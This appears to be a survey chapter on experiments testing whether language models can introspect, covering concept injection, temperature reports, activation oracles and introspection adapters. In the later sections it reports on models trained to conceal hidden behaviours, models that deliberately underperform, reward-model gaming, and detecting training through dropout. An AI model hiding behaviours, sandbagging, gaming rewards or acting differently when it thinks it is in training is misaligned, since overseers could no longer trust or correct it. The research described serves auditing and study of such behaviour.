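These reports go beyond the simplest self-simulation, since the weights show up only across many choices and the models did not see their own choices. But Plunkett and colleagues are agnostic about whether the models introspect. Learning the preferences may also have created a tendency to report them correctly. And because the preferences belong to Macbeth, a model could learn from the examples that he dislikes high ceilings and report this as a fact about him, as a reader could about a character in a novel.

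*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* used the same task to examine how the reports arise. Its 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to choose well long before it could report accurately. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. Smaller Qwen3 models came to choose about as well but did not develop accurate reports of the new preferences. Evidently, a model can choose well without being able to report how it chooses.

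The accurate model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. The researchers suggest that the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words can use the preferences only if they are available early enough. A second experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they also trained later layers.

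They also checked whether choosing and reporting depended on the same weights. They built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and scored how much each part of the added weights mattered for each task. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The groups overlap, so a low similarity does not show that a particular model's reports are wrong. The scores are also approximate, but direct interventions supported the same conclusion. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, the accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the effect on the other task.

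This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it indicates that the report and the choice share a cause. But a program that stores its preferences in a file can use that file to make choices and can also print it. The five numbers are a functional abstraction of the model's choices and leave out how the network combines them.

### The dispute over privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example that people know whether they are hungry without watching themselves eat. Researchers disagree about whether a model's report must draw on such access to count as introspection.

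In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) define a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They consider two cases and conclude that only one is introspection.

In the case that Comșa and Shanahan reject as an example of introspection, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which was impossible. They consider the account an imitation of how human writers describe their work.

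The case Comșa and Shanahan accept concerns sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The system divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, as entropy neurons do, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely words. A model has no direct access to this setting. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the judgement indirectly, by changing the sentence Gemini judged.

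Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can now correctly report whether they have a fever, and their body temperature caused the report. But this is not introspection, because anyone could have read the thermometer. For a self-report to count as introspection, Song and colleagues require the process that produces it to be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

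They also tested the temperature example on four models from OpenAI and Google. They asked each model for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always said their temperature was "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, they compared a model's judgement of its own temperature with those of other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. The model was no more accurate than the others, and none did better than chance. The reports were therefore unreliable, but a tie at chance level is weak evidence about what a more capable model could do.

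Comșa and Shanahan reasonably answer the demand for privileged access by pointing out that some philosophers and psychologists think people understand their own minds partly by the same reasoning they apply to others. A strict criterion could therefore exclude much of what we call human introspection. Comșa and Shanahan also note that a model could do its reasoning in a hidden monologue. But Song and colleagues' criterion has a practical use for anyone who wants to learn about a model, because it tests whether the model's report adds anything to what an observer could find out with no more effort. The same test matters when a model reports labels taken from its activations, since controls have shown that such labels can often be guessed from the input.

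Whether Binder's result shows privileged access depends on what the observer may do. Song and colleagues cite it as evidence of privileged access in larger models after training, and it does look like that when the observer is an outsider such as GPT-4o. But their definition lets a third party prompt the model. Such an observer can run Llama on the words "Near the summits of Mount" and read the second letter of its output, which probably takes no more computation than asking Llama to predict that letter. On a literal reading of the definition, self-simulation of a short answer would then not count as introspection. A report of preferences that show up only over many choices is a better candidate, because an observer would have to run the model many times to recover them. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) still describes privileged access in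 language models as a matter of debate, and its results neither support nor contradict it in models without further training.

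## Whether language models can detect their own internal states

Concept injection is a better-controlled test of privileged access than reports of preferences, because the conversation's text is the same with and without an injection. If the model reports the injection before writing anything unusual, the information must have come from its internal state.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words, such as "bread", much as he made the one for "all caps". For each word, he took Claude's activations on a request to talk about it and subtracted the average for 100 other words. In a toy model with three activations, the request about "bread" might give (5, 1, 2) and the other words might average (3, 1, 0). The vector for "bread" is then (2, 0, 2), and injecting it at strength 2 adds (4, 0, 4) to the residual stream.

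In the experiment, a researcher tells Claude that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply. A trial counts as a success only if the reply makes sense and claims to detect a thought before naming the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all these conditions about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the generally available Claude models claimed to detect an injected thought.

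Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, not through words the model has already written. A model that keeps bringing up bread, and concludes from this that it has bread on its mind, fails this criterion because any reader could conclude the same from the text. Finally, the report must derive from a second-order representation of the state, which Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation.

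The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, because an injection might produce the right answer in some simpler way. It might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 other questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not answer yes more often. The model might also report detecting a thought only because this lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey therefore changed the question so that the model could talk about any concept even if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported an injection in 18% of 50 trials.

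The ability depends heavily on the experimental setup. It was strongest when Lindsey injected the vector about two-thirds of the way through the network. The model detected random vectors only when they were much longer than the usual concept vectors, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it answered "yes" 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised what was happening.

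### Accepting a word as its own

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests whether a model uses such information without being asked to look inside itself. Claude reads a sentence and is asked what word comes to mind, but Lindsey fills in the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asks whether Claude meant to say that word or said it by accident. Claude usually says it was an accident.

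Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added the "bread" vector to Claude's activations on the original sentence, before the answer. This time, Claude often accepted the word as intentional. Adding the vector after the answer, while Claude read the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. So Claude seems to check the word against something it computed earlier, and Lindsey suggests certain attention heads could make this comparison. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the network, at a different layer from the detection of injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

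When Claude accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, much like the people in the choice blindness experiments.

### Noticing an injection without naming it

Lindsey's success rate does not show whether noticing an injected concept and naming it occur together. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measures each separately in two large open-weight models, using 821 concepts. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the injection layers, excluding incoherent replies.

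| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| Reported an injection when there was none | 0 of 30 trials | 0 of 50 trials |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models misidentified the injected concept, they guessed common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had partial information about the concept, their wrong guesses should have been near misses, such as "butter" for "bread". Qwen also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word, but even excluding "apple", its wrong guesses were more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but do not reliably detect what it is.

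Three further experiments support this. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's first reply, "Ok.", with the concept itself ("Bread."). At every layer, this helped both models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. In another, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. In the third, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer.

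The model may therefore name the concept correctly because the injection keeps pushing it towards the word until it writes it, as in Lindsey's thought experiment about "love". The evidence that models detect their own states rests mainly on their noticing the injection.

Even when a model seems to notice an injection, its report partly reflects a tendency to say yes. Questions about breathing underwater are too simple to reveal this tendency, so Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen questions more similar to the one about injections. During strong injections at layer 30, it said that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. At many other layers, it reported injections into a different model as often as injections into itself. At only some layers, it reported injections into itself more often than it said yes to any of these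 other questions.

Outputs can also understate what a model detects. When the models output "no" despite an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but later layers suppressed the "yes".

### How Gemma overrides a default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, detects injected concepts. They injected the concepts at layer 37 and analysed the later layers with transcoders, which are imitation networks like the one researchers used to trace how Claude does addition.

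They found two kinds of feature. From layer 45 onwards, "gate" features favour the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features respond to disturbances, each to disturbances in a particular direction. Some relate to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to things like interjections in informal text. An injection slightly activates many carriers, which suppress the gates, so the model no longer says "No" by default.

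To test this account, Macar and colleagues reset the leading gates to the values they have without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary ones, the model reported nonexistent injections in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate. Features that favour "Yes" had no comparable effect, so the model reports an injection mainly because its "No" response has been suppressed.

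The circuit has much the same shape as the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lets familiar names override a default refusal.

It also helps explain why a model can notice a concept without being able to name it. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers converge on the same gates, where most of the information about the concept is lost. Naming depends on other mechanisms in later layers. When the researchers made the model begin its reply by saying it had detected a thought, it named the concept 57.7% of the time, and resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%.

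A single direction in the activations that makes the model say "yes" can't account for the results, because the opposite direction should then make it say "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection in both directions.

No single attention head in Gemma was critical for detection, but Claude's reports of injected concepts depend heavily on a small group of heads that carry J-space contents.

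### Which kind of training produces detection

Lindsey found that base models often report injections that have not happened, and that none of those he tested did better than chance overall. Macar and colleagues found the same in Gemma's base model, which reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without. The strongest gate also responded much less to injections in that model than in the post-trained one.

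To find out when the ability appears, they used OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish copies from every stage of training. After pretraining, its developers trained it to imitate good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. After this stage, the model still reported injections more often when there was none than when there was one. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, false alarms fell to almost zero and the model detected some real injections.

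The researchers then repeated this step themselves with 5,000 pairs of replies. After DPO, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false alarm rate. After training on the preferred replies alone, it was 13.5 points below. The subject of the replies mattered little, since pairs from any one domain produced some ability. The contrast between better and worse replies seems to be the important part. Nobody trained OLMo to look for injections, and Macar and colleagues did not work out why this contrast leads it to detect them.

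Post-training can also hide a model's ability to detect its internal states. Developers often teach assistants to deny having thoughts or feelings. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a single extra vector to improve detection also raised the detection rate sharply.

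### Labels that a reader could guess

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can report states that arise without injection. The experiment borrows from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations at one layer, measured how far the average pointed in a chosen direction, and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. The model then saw a list of labelled sentences and had to label a new one.

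One direction best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, second most and so on. The model labelled sentences more accurately with more examples. It was most accurate on the moral direction, and more accurate on the early principal components than on the later ones. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor part of their activity, a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the activations.

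In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that a model could solve this task from the sentences alone. If every sentence labelled 1 describes something cruel, a person with no access to the model could label the next one. They therefore shuffled the moral labels before working out the direction. The new direction was still a property of the model's activations, but it no longer matched any obvious meaning. Accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always guessing the more common label.

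For the principal components, a linear probe predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The probe was trained on the input embeddings, which are the vectors that represent words before any layer processes them.

Li and colleagues could reply that a model may be able to monitor only meaningful directions, and so should fail on an arbitrary one. The results are consistent with this, but they still aren't evidence of monitoring, because the text alone is enough to predict the labels for the meaningful directions. Singh and colleagues accept that their probes show neither how the model solves the task nor that every experiment of this kind must fail.

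Singh and colleagues found the same problem in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, a study by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026). A prompt in that study might say that George Auriol worked in London, when the correct answer is Paris. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly the model's activations encoded each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained probes on only the embeddings of two names, such as Paris and London. For Gemma 3 27B, the best probe predicted the group for the correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model itself. The names may be enough because models have learned more about frequently mentioned people and places.

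Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer, and the model's reports changed accordingly. This shows that the reports depend on the altered state. But if the model was estimating the group from the names, altering its representation of a name would change the estimate too.

The objection also applies to experiments in which models try to control their activations. A model that has to raise a score can write sentences like those that scored highly, without consulting its activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* used a stricter design meant to ensure privileged access, and found significant control in only some settings across four models. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates two forms of real control. A model might consult its activations to choose what to write, or it might change how it processes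 a sentence, even one it didn't write. The first is impossible when another model writes the sentences.

### Injections and suggestive prompts

Concept injection avoids this objection because the text is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues point out that Lindsey's trials cannot distinguish between a model that detects interference with its activations and one that detects anything unusual. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt itself pushes the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it is obsessed with olives and must mention them in every reply.

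| Trial | Is the model's state unusual? | Has someone altered its activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | No | No |
| Injected concept | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt that pushes a concept | Yes | No |

Lindsey used only the first two kinds of trial, on which both questions have the same answer. In the third kind, a model that responds to anything unusual will wrongly report an injection.

Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so they tested open-weight ones. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on none of the ordinary trials, 10.9% of trials with an injected concept, and 48.5% of trials with a suggestive prompt. However, these trials allowed only two answers, and a model whose prompt says it is obsessed with olives might reasonably label this an injected thought.

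A fairer test lets the model choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and nothing. With one wording of this question, Llama 3.1 70B answered "injection" on 40% of injected trials and "prompt" almost as often, on 38%. On trials with a suggestive prompt, it answered "nothing" 55% of the time, "prompt" 28% and "injection" 17%. The higher rate of "injection" answers on injected trials suggests some sensitivity to the difference. With the other wording, its answers were near chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly reported that nothing had happened.

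The injections may also have been unusually hard to tell from text. In the main experiment, the best results for Llama 3.1 70B came from injecting at layer 2 of 80. A vector added so early acts on representations close to the words themselves, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best two-thirds of the way through the model. Singh and colleagues argue that success in Lindsey's version of the experiment isn't enough to establish introspection, but they don't claim that models lack it. They think training could probably teach a model to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

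### Finding the disturbance

Asking a model where a disturbance occurred, rather than whether one occurred, avoids the problem of a general tendency to say yes. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the affected token's label or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written.

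| | Found the right position | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The rates are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Performance also depended on the labels. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

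Two groups of attention heads produce the answer. "Gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which position. To separate their effects, Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models' answers matched the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the position.

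The size of a disturbance did not determine whether the models could locate it. With random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, the models performed below chance. Concepts that the models located well did not disturb the gate heads' inputs much more than other concepts, but the heads were better aligned to read those disturbances. A model may therefore miss a large disturbance because no head is set up to read it.

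Models can also locate meaningless disturbances to their activations. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed eight models two sentences and disturbed the activations on one of them, either by setting random activations to zero, as dropout does, or by adding random noise. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model could pick the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. At suitable strengths, the models could still correctly say which of two sentences was about animals when the other one was disturbed, so they were not simply picking the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

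This result is compatible with the failure with random vectors because the experiments used different methods. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every token of a sentence at every layer, while Zou and colleagues altered one token at one layer, at a strength they had chosen for concepts.

Two Qwen models could even tell dropout from noise without examples, and their accuracy rose as the disturbance grew stronger. They could also tell them apart when the choices were called "masking" and "jitter", but not with any of 50 pairs of unrelated labels. None of the eight models had been trained with either disturbance, according to their developers' documentation. Some developers do use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards, so a model that recognised dropout might be able to tell whether it was in training, whatever the prompt said.

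### What locating a disturbance requires

A model may need very little self-knowledge to locate a disturbance. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences by injecting vectors at the first layer, each four times as long as a typical activation vector. They then compared OLMo 3 32B's answers with those of a linear probe trained on the model's activations.

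| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is 11.1%, so early in training the activations already revealed the location almost perfectly while the model could not report it at all. Even before training, with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. In further tests on untrained networks, a strong disturbance was still detectable 256 tokens later. Attention layers mix information from earlier positions into later ones even with random weights, so a trace of the disturbance reaches the end of the prompt.

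To answer correctly, the model must still learn to turn this trace into a sentence number, but it doesn't need a general ability to inspect its own processing. Rubin and colleagues also caution that the model may not use the same information as the probe. Its accuracy depended strongly on where the disturbance entered. With an injection at layer 6 instead of the first layer, the finished base model was right only 37.7% of the time.

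Fornasiere and colleagues likewise found that OLMo's base model could locate a disturbed sentence better than chance. This can be consistent with the finding that base models cannot detect injections, because picking the more disturbed of two sentences requires only a comparison, while answering yes or no also requires a threshold for how much disturbance counts. Fornasiere and colleagues also found that DPO made OLMo more reluctant to say yes when it was uncertain, without making it less sensitive.

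A better threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gemma's base model answered yes about equally often with and without an injection, and a stricter threshold might not have created a difference. The disturbances also differed, and noise at every layer is probably easier to detect than one concept at one layer.

### When one state is about another

Passing all these tests, including the one with suggestive prompts, would still not count as introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense, which also requires the model's report to depend on a second-order representation. Reading out its own activations is not enough, because every transformer does that in every task, including tasks nobody would call introspection, such as judging whether a review is positive.

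They compare introspection with reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The marker in bubble sort is an ordinary value. A reflective version could look up its variables, find that one of them records swaps, and report that variable's value.

A model's correct report about its internal state doesn't show whether the model represents that state as its own or only responds to it. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become too large. The rule might be very reliable, but it responds to the activations without representing them as a state of the system, much as a metal strip bends in the heat.

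They offer no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes anything a representation of something else, but they describe what would count as stronger evidence. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence. Researchers should also be able to separate the state from the cue that triggers it, for example by testing large activations that nobody has altered.

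The mechanistic studies meet some of these requirements. The random vectors in Zou and colleagues' experiment show that size alone would not explain their results, and the opposite injections in Gemma rule out a single direction that means "yes". Gemma's carriers also respond to many different disturbances and pass the result to shared gates, much as a general detector of abnormality would.

But neither study tested its circuit on suggestive prompts, so the gates might respond to those the same way. Many of Gemma's gates are also active around negative answers in ordinary text, which suggests they represent the answer "no" rather than the state of the model's activations.

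Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. It meets Lindsey's criteria if the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it by an internal route, and the report does more than translate it into words. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey defines introspective awareness by what a model can do, but they criticize the stronger reading that the phrase suggests. Macar and colleagues say it is unclear how to define the difference between simulated and genuine introspection.

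Lindsey's forced-word experiment comes closest to showing a model using information about its own state for another purpose. Claude drew on its earlier activations to decide whether a word was its own, although nobody had told it to look for an injection. But it may only have compared the word with a stored prediction, which it could do without representing that prediction as its own.

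## Trained self-reports and outside readings

Claude can detect injected concepts about one time in five without being trained to do so. Some researchers have tried to get more reliable information by training models to report their internal states. Others have built tools that read the activations, so they don't have to rely on what the model says.

### Asking which expert the router chose

In an October 2026 study, Geiping trained open-weight models to answer questions about their own computation, such as which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Ordinary training gives a model no way to answer these questions, because the answers depend on the model's own weights and don't appear in any text.

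Geiping's training software read each correct answer from the same run of the network that it used to calculate the error. Answers recorded in advance could become outdated, because training changes the router too. Suppose the router ranks expert 12 first for "cat" when the researcher records the answer, but expert 30 by the time the model trains on it. A model that reported its routing correctly would answer 30 and be penalised. It could lower its error only by learning which expert number tends to go with which word. Geiping also gave a tenth of the usual weight to examples with the most common answer for that word and question, so the model gained little by memorising typical answers.

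The models were trained first on fixed question templates and then on conversations they had partly generated. The main model, LFM2.5-8B, has 32 experts per layer. Geiping compared it with a lookup table that gives the most frequent answer for the same word, layer and question.

| Question about a given word | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest at this layer? | 19.0% | 62.8% |
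| What was the likeliest next token, apart from the one that followed? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was the next-token prediction? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| What share of the routing weight did the top expert get? | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| From which layer on did the prediction stay the same? | 40.2% | 42.1% |

The model learned almost nothing about the last two quantities. High scores can also be misleading. When Geiping asked what probability an intermediate layer gave to the word that followed, the model was right 78.1% of the time and the lookup table 76.5%.

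These scores do not show whether the model reads the router's decision or infers the likely decision. Rounding differences allow a partial test because they can change which of two nearly tied experts the router chooses, even when the text is identical. In these near ties, the model usually named one of the two experts but could only guess which one the router had chosen. When Geiping also forced the router to use different experts, accuracy stayed above chance except when a random expert replaced the top one. A model that estimates the likely experts without reading the decision might produce the same pattern.

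The training left general ability about the same, with some exceptions. On school mathematics problems, LFM2.5-8B scored 83.9% before training and between 79.9% and 84.0% after both stages, depending on which questions it had learned. Every trained version did worse on harder problems, with scores falling from 87.8% to as low as 77.0%. One version of a larger model, Qwen3.6, lost 30 points on the school problems. Geiping attributes such losses to training settings that further tuning could probably fix. The only large gain was Qwen3.6's on a 30-question mathematics contest. GLM-4.7 did worse on that contest in every version.

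LFM2.5-8B could therefore solve most school mathematics problems before it could report which expert had handled a word, and learning to report this did not make it better at solving them. This is direct evidence that a language model can perform well on such tasks without this knowledge. The knowledge might still help with other tasks, such as choosing which of its own experts to switch off, but none of the tests rewarded it.

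### Explaining oneself and explaining others

If a model has privileged access to its own computation, it should learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training models to predict the results of standard interpretability experiments. In one task, the model predicted how an output would change if a researcher swapped in activations from another prompt. In another, it predicted how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "Hint: B" were removed. The table shows how often the predictions were exactly right.

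| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Swapped activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Untrained, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although its answer changed in about half of them.

Li and colleagues also had models describe what activates a given direction inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B learned to do this better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, and it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training data. But Llama 3 8B, a related model with similar activations, described these directions about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. The advantage seems to come from similarity between networks, as Song and colleagues suspected when they compared models with nearly identical ones. The outside explainer in the table belongs to a different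 model family, so similarity could explain that gap too.

Each of these explainers describes a frozen copy of the target model, because training changes the explainer's own computation. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, instead trained small Llama models to report their current states. The model read ten sentences and had to say which one contained an injected concept. They avoided yes-or-no questions because, in Llama 3.1 8B, an injection made "yes" more likely by the same amount whether they asked about injected thoughts or about the Moon being made of green cheese.

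Averaged over many layers and strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The 8-billion-parameter model improved less, from 16.8% to 28.3%. Hahami and colleagues report that the skill transferred to a task the smaller model had not practised, picking the more strongly disturbed of two sentences. Its accuracy there rose from 30.2% to 52.2% in the best version, but guessing would give 50%. Its score on a broad knowledge exam fell by one to three points in the versions that learned best. Rubin and colleagues found that even untrained networks carry a trace of a disturbance to the end of the text, so the training may mainly teach the model to turn that trace into a sentence number.

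Karvonen and colleagues, who had traced Gemma's mistake about a function to the names "max" and "min", trained models on the results of such experiments. A model was given one of its own conversations and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. Training substantially improved its predictions on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on questions with planted hints. Training models to explain the causes in their own words gave mixed results. Predictions about edits have little practical use, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. An explanation would be more useful because it might point to a cause that nobody had thought of testing.

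### Questioning the activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used one on a model trained to make the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle revealed both the word and the aim of the game.

An oracle can also answer correctly without extracting any hidden information. It may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. Asking for the secret word is a better test than most because the word does not appear in the conversation, though the oracle may still infer it from the clues.

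Oracles are also sensitive to how a question is worded. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's score by 10%. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a simple training method with a single set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

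### Adapters that make a model describe its habits

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. It combines self-report with outside help, since the model writes the description but would not have done so without the adapter. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter on hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then attached it to models with habits that were not in its training data.

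The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI investigator interviewed each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals.

The adapter also makes models report habits they do not have, usually ones from the adapter's training examples. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that deliberately underperform and that the ten methods in an earlier study had not reliably identified. With the adapter attached, these models reported some kind of underperformance in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that did not underperform.

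Even correct reports left out the underlying cause. One model had learned dozens of habits that all served to earn high scores from a reward model, the program that rates answers during training. The adapter brought out 16 of its 52 possible habits, compared with 2 when the model answered unaided, but never the goal behind them. Nine other models complied with harmful requests written in code. With the adapter, they often reported that they complied but never mentioned the code. These reports are functional abstractions of what each model has learned to do.

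The adapter may need to add very little. A single fixed vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already available in the model and only needed to be elicited, but they do not claim the models introspect in the strict sense.

### Translating activations into English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in text without needing a question. It uses two modified copies of the model under study: a verbaliser, which turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor, which turns that text back into an activation. Training rewards them when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts NLAs with sparse autoencoders, whose features someone has to label afterwards.

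The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on reconstruction. A score of 0.7 means that the average squared distance between activations and their reconstructions is 30% of the average squared distance between activations and their mean. Using the mean activation as every reconstruction would score 0.

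The two copies could develop a private code, so a good score does not guarantee a true description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

NLAs still get many details wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Claims about the theme of a text are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur at neighbouring positions are more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they cannot check claims about what the model is thinking in the same way.

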